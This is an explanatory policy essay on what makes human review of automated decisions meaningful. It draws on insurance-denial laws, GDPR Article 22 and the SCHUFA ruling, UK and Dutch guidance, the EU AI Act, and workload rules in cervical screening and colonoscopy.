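"Individually" seems to rule out signing 50 denials with one click. "Any other source" covers nurses as well as software, so the law also applies to the "click and close" denials that Debby Day described at Cigna, where the doctor pasted in a nurse's wording. The word "solely" weakens the law, because a doctor who accepts the recommendation after glancing at one lab result could claim to have relied on both.

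An earlier House version of Arizona's bill would have banned insurers from using AI to deny care for any reason that involves medical judgment. The enacted text doesn't mention AI, so software may still prepare a refusal, but whether the refusal is legal depends on what the medical director does with it. The law doesn't specify how long the director must spend on a review or require a record of what the director read.

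A separate Arizona law, HB 2054, ended the requirement that the medical director physically sign the written denial. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible. Those records are more useful to an auditor than a signature because an auditor can use them to calculate the maximum average time each director could have spent per decision.

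### The European ban and the SCHUFA ruling

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorized by law. Otherwise, a company must involve a human in the decision.

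*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes official European guidelines that say a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". Neither Article 22 nor this test specifies how many minutes a review must take.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) extended Article 22 to some recommendations. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that it merely supplied information and the lender made the decision.

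The court held that the score counted as the decision if the lender relied on it heavily, because otherwise nobody would have had to explain the result to OQ. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had weighted the data, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

After this ruling, a lender can't show that its review is real just by having a loan officer spend ten minutes on each application. If the officer refuses everyone with a low score, the score still determines the outcome. Better evidence would be that applicants with the same score get different answers when the rest of their files differ.

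The ruling has led to enforcement. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 decision by the Austrian regulator against the credit agency KSV1870. The agency may not calculate the complainant's scores and pass them on for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent.

One regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, did mention time. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a press release published on the day of the ruling, the office wrote that the person making the final decision "needs expertise and enough time" to scrutinize the machine's proposal. The press release doesn't bind courts or define "enough". The office also wrote that lenders can't check how a score came about and are "effectively forced to blindly trust" it. More time wouldn't help a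 loan officer who can see only the score.

### What Dutch guidance adds, and what the Uber fine leaves open

In the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, workload is one of the factors that can determine whether human review is meaningful. PrivacyWeb's notice about the consultation, *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*, explains that time constraints on an employee can affect the outcome of a decision. The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

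A single minimum review time couldn't sensibly cover even two of the draft's examples. In one, an algorithm flags an unusually high amount as possible fraud, but somebody has put the comma in the wrong place. A reviewer may recognize that mistake in seconds. In the other, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The reviewer may have to contact the person to find that out, which could take days.

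The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns about pressure from employers. In its example, an intermediary decides claims for insurers and tells the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favor policyholders too often. Those reviewers might not be free to decide even if they had plenty of time and full formal authority.

The regulator says the circumstances of each case are decisive, and its draft is not a checklist. But the draft does suggest ways to test reviewers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that organizations could track the override rate and plant misleading data.

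In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing them. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions, but it doesn't show how much review is enough. It was also the second-largest ever under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Uber's process suspended drivers with low customer ratings or suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover and reports that Uber has appealed.

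The regulator objected to decisions it considered automated. A company whose employees approve every deactivation after three seconds would be a harder case, because someone would have to prove that the employees contributed nothing to the decisions.

### When a glance doesn't count in Britain

The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made "meaningful human involvement" the test of whether a decision is solely automated. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, sets out what the human should do or have:

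- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list doesn't include having enough time. In the guidance, "timing" refers to reviewing the decision before the organization applies it. The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so a reviewer's workload could still count.

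The human should meet these criteria in every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Under the draft, a doctor who approved an insurance rule once and then read a random sample of files wouldn't make each refusal a human decision. The ICO excludes cases where software merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A limit of one eye test a year might qualify for this exclusion, but a judgment about medical necessity would not.

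The ICO's clearest example is a recruitment case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, in which software labels job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

Neither the manager's power to disagree nor the written policy made a difference. An average review time for the whole process would hide the problem, so an auditor would need separate times for red, amber and green applicants.

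Most employers the ICO spoke to said their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested that the tools often made the decisions in practice. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask organizations about their own checking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a survey of organizations that use AI. In that survey, 84 percent said they checked automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and only 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures do not show how often the checks found anything.

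EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that the rules left a loophole for "a human pressing a button" while software makes the meaningful decisions. The recruitment case suggests the ICO would treat such decisions as automated. But the organization itself first judges whether its review is meaningful, and it can avoid some legal duties by deciding that it is.

In 2019 the ICO already advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In its current draft, the ICO says organizations should keep a record of how the human was involved. This record could help distinguish routine approval from justified agreement if it contains more than a ticked box.

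### What happens when British reviewers fail the test

A British organization whose reviewers approve recommendations without real review can often acknowledge that its decisions are automated. It must then tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, give them a human review if they ask for one, and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says this review must not be tokenistic either, and that the organization normally has one month to act on a request.

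This is more honest than paying a doctor to sign refusals unread. It could also let the doctor spend time where it does more good, on patients who think the decision is wrong and may have new evidence. But patients who don't appeal would get no human review, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal.

Health insurers also have less freedom to take this route. The ICO says an organization can use this route for decisions based on sensitive information, such as medical records, only if it has explicit consent from the person affected, or a contract or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. An insurer that can't meet those conditions still needs a person meaningfully involved in each decision.

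The British rules may become more precise. A consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code isn't expected to take effect until 2027, and in November The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

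### The AI Act's duties on software makers and users

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software as well as the decision. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness. Human oversight must aim "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

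Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" to include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. Article 14 sets no minimum review time. Its only numerical requirement applies when software identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. At least two qualified people must then normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

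The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, later than planned, and in August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It is too early to know whether courts will accept a brief review under Article 14.

Two people who each spend three seconds on a decision could satisfy the wording of a two-person rule. If each independently missed half of the errors, together they would miss a quarter. But people who see the same recommendation don't make independent mistakes, so the second reviewer could catch far fewer of the errors the first one missed.

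### One hundred smears a day

Cervical smear screening has the longest history of a legal limit on reviewers' workload. A doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches them under a microscope for signs of cancer or early disease. Most slides are normal, and a few abnormal cells can be anywhere on a slide, so a tired or hurried person can easily miss them.

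In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal reported that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers because overworked screeners, some of them paid by the slide, were rushing. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The regulations under that law limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours across all workplaces. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine no more than 50.

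The legal limit works out to an average of 288 seconds per slide. An inspector can check it using a slide count and a timesheet, both of which laboratories must record for each screener.

Under the regulations, 100 slides is an absolute maximum and must not become a performance target. A supervisor must set an individual limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking some of the slides the screener called normal, and reassess it at least every six months. A screener who misses too many abnormalities at 80 slides should get a lower limit, even though 80 is below the legal maximum.

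The ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, scans the slide and selects 22 areas for the screener to examine. The screener can sign the slide out without viewing the rest if all 22 look normal, but examines the whole slide if something looks suspicious.

Regulators then had to decide how to count a slide toward the daily limit when a machine has read it first. Under the method the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in 2010, a slide counts as half if the screener views only the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if they view those areas and then the whole slide. If the screener examines the whole slide by eye without using the selected areas, it still counts as one.

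| What the screener examines | Most slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole slide, without the machine | 100 | 288 seconds |
| Selected areas only | 200 | 144 seconds |
| Selected areas, plus the whole slide for one in five | 142 | 203 seconds |
| Selected areas, plus the whole slide every time | 66 | 436 seconds |

The half-slide rule assumes that the machine halves the work, so it allows screeners 200 slides a day when they look only at the selected areas. Research soon cast doubt on how much of that allowance they could use. Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) stated their finding in the title of their study, *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System Leads to Significant Reductions in Screening Accuracy*. Their threshold is half of what the rule allows.

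A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology considered the FDA's limits extremely high. It recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day and no more than seven hours of screening, which together allow six minutes per slide. The task force also recommended that screeners examine the whole slide in at least 15 percent of cases, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher.

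A daily limit doesn't stop a screener who is behind schedule from catching up by trusting the machine's selection and ordering fewer full examinations. The task force therefore set the 15 percent minimum for full examinations, the part of the work that hurried people are most likely to skip. An insurer could similarly require its doctors to open the original medical record, and not just the software's summary, for a set share of refusals.

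A workload limit can also become outdated when the software changes. Reading slides by eye and reading them with a machine are different tasks, and regulators had to guess how many machine-assisted slides should count as one slide read by eye. If that number is too high, the legal limit may allow screeners to work so fast that they start to miss disease.

### Six minutes to look for polyps

Colonoscopy, by contrast, uses a minimum time. The doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and does most of the examination while slowly pulling it back. The time this takes is called the withdrawal time. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

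American professional bodies adopted a six-minute target in the early 2000s. It applies to a doctor's average over examinations in which the doctor found nothing to remove, so individual examinations can be shorter. Removing a growth takes time, so including examinations with removals would make doctors who found more growths look slower.

The best-known evidence is *Colonoscopic Withdrawal Times and Adenoma Detection during Screening Colonoscopy* (2006), in which Robert Barclay and colleagues compared 12 experienced doctors in one practice. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes in examinations where they removed no polyps.

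| | Doctors averaging under 6 minutes | Doctors averaging 6 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with any growth found | 11.8% | 28.3% |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The difference is large, but the doctors chose their own speeds, and the slower ones may also have had better technique or been more willing to look behind folds. Requiring a careless doctor to take six minutes would not necessarily make them more thorough.

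There is some evidence that the difference affects patients later. In 2015, Aasma Shaukat and colleagues studied nearly 77,000 screening colonoscopies by 51 doctors in Minnesota. Patients of doctors who averaged less than six minutes were 2.3 times as likely as other doctors' patients to develop bowel cancer before their next scheduled examination. This study also compared doctors who chose their own speeds, but it counted cancers, whereas many of the growths in Barclay's study would never have become dangerous.

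Mandeep Sawhney and colleagues (2008) analyzed 23,910 colonoscopies by 42 doctors at a Boston hospital that introduced and enforced a seven-minute minimum. Compliance rose from 65 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the doctors did not find more polyps.

Some reviewers may have simply waited for the time to pass, or worked more slowly without looking more carefully. Most may also have already been thorough enough that the extra time made little difference. We can't tell which explanation is right from compliance alone, but compliance clearly wasn't a good measure of improvement.

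Barclay's group got a better result when it combined a minimum time with instructions for using it. Its doctors agreed on how to inspect the bowel and on an eight-minute withdrawal, with a timer that sounded every two minutes to help them spread their attention over the whole bowel. The share of patients in whom they found a growth rose from 23.5 to 34.7 percent. The study compared the same practice before and after the change, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

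A randomized trial isolates the effect of time better. Shengbing Zhao and colleagues (2022) assigned about 1,000 patients in China to a colonoscope withdrawal of at least six or at least nine minutes. Doctors found an adenoma in 27.1 percent of the six-minute group and 36.6 percent of the nine-minute group. If the longer withdrawal added three minutes per patient, doctors would spend 300 extra minutes on 100 patients and find adenomas in 9.5 more of them, or roughly half an hour for each additional patient with an adenoma.

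Extra time can help, but the Boston results show that a rule about time doesn't always do so. Doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting what they find, whereas those under a hospital policy may know only that they are being timed. In 2024, two American professional bodies raised the recommended average time to eight minutes. They also want doctors to track how often they find adenomas, which makes it harder to satisfy the guideline just by waiting.

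### Choosing between a standard and a number

A numerical limit on workload is much easier to enforce than a standard such as "meaningful" review. An inspector who knows that a medical director signed 20,000 refusals in a month can apply the limit without deciding what "meaningful" means. Under a standard, the inspector has to find out what the director looked at, and without logs that usually means asking the director. Judge McNulty could apply a standard to Pressler's four-second review because the firm had recorded the time and admitted what its lawyer did. Many people who suspect that nobody read their file have no such record or admission to rely on.

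Standards fit more cases than fixed minimum review times. A doctor who knows a patient can safely dismiss a drug alert in two seconds, and a legal minimum of 30 seconds would waste time on every such alert. A standard also covers failures unrelated to speed, such as a reviewer who never sees the documents or one whose manager forbids disagreement.

A maximum number of cases per day has a further advantage over a minimum time per case, because it lets reviewers divide their time. Suppose an insurance doctor gets 60 easy requests that need two minutes each and 20 hard ones that need 18:

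| Rule | Easy requests | Hard requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 a day | 60 × 2 minutes | 20 × 18 minutes | 8 hours |
| At least 6 minutes each | 60 × 6 minutes | 20 × 18 minutes | 12 hours |

In this example, the daily limit lets the doctor give every request the time it needs and still finish in a normal working day. The minimum was meant to protect patients, but the doctor would have to either work 12 hours or cut the hard requests to six minutes, the same as the easy ones, which takes time away from the patients who need it most.

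The daily limit would not stop a doctor from rushing through all 80 requests in two hours and spending the other six on something else. The smear regulations partly prevent this by tying the number of slides allowed to the hours spent screening, though under a similar rule a doctor could still leave files open for eight hours.

A limit also has to reflect the kind of case. The 288 seconds allowed for a smear would be almost enough to read a 1,200-word insurance file once at average speed, but far too little for a 60-page surgical record. Regulators would have to lower the limit whenever software took over the easy requests. Insurers would probably object to each reduction, because it would require them to hire more doctors.

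A sensible rule for insurers could combine a legal standard with workload limits. The law would require the doctor to make an individual decision based on specified documents, and the insurer would have to report cases and hours per doctor. Regulators would set a high maximum workload to stop the most extreme practices, then lower it where accuracy tests showed a need. The maximum alone would have caught PxDx, where the busiest director had at most 9.5 seconds per claim in normal working hours, but not a doctor who spent ten minutes on each file and always followed the recommendation.

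### Green's argument that oversight rules protect bad software

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, thinks better definitions of human review don't solve the main problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms.

His first argument is that telling reviewers to exercise independent judgment doesn't make them able to do so. The policies assume that people can recognize when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, but experiments suggest that they often can't. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones.

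He then argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes governments more willing to use flawed software. An agency can answer every complaint about its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person, who serves as a "liability sponge".

Green therefore wants to move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify why one is appropriate for the decision at all. If it relies on human oversight, it would also need evidence that this oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the proposal and reject it.

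The argument is strongest where the software is allowed mainly because a human is involved. For example, if WISeR's clinicians confirmed nearly every refusal without catching the mistakes, their presence could make people worry too little about the companies' incentive to refuse.

Imperfect review may still prevent some harm. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them, so removing the reviewers could have made things worse. But Green could argue that an agency with such bad software should have stopped using it, and that adding reviewers made it easier to continue.

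Another reply is that Crootof and colleagues list reasons besides accuracy for involving people, such as dignity and accountability, and Green's evidence doesn't refute those. But a doctor who signs without looking does little for either, and a patient who found out might feel less respected than one who got an openly automated refusal.

The law professor Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable but would still keep them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions should expect overseers to lack competence or have bad incentives, and should build in checks on them. Democracies already treat officials this way, with limited terms, shared decisions, courts and a duty to give reasons.

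The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concedes part of Green's point in its guidance. It warns that its many questions about human intervention could hide a larger problem, such as an unethical decision or an algorithm that nobody should use for the purpose. A reviewer can do everything on the list and still be applying a bad policy.

Green's demand for evidence seems practical, because smear-screening laboratories re-examine slides that a screener has called normal and can lower that screener's workload if the results are poor. The insurance laws require much less. California requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically, but not to measure how many of its mistakes their doctors catch, and Arizona requires neither.
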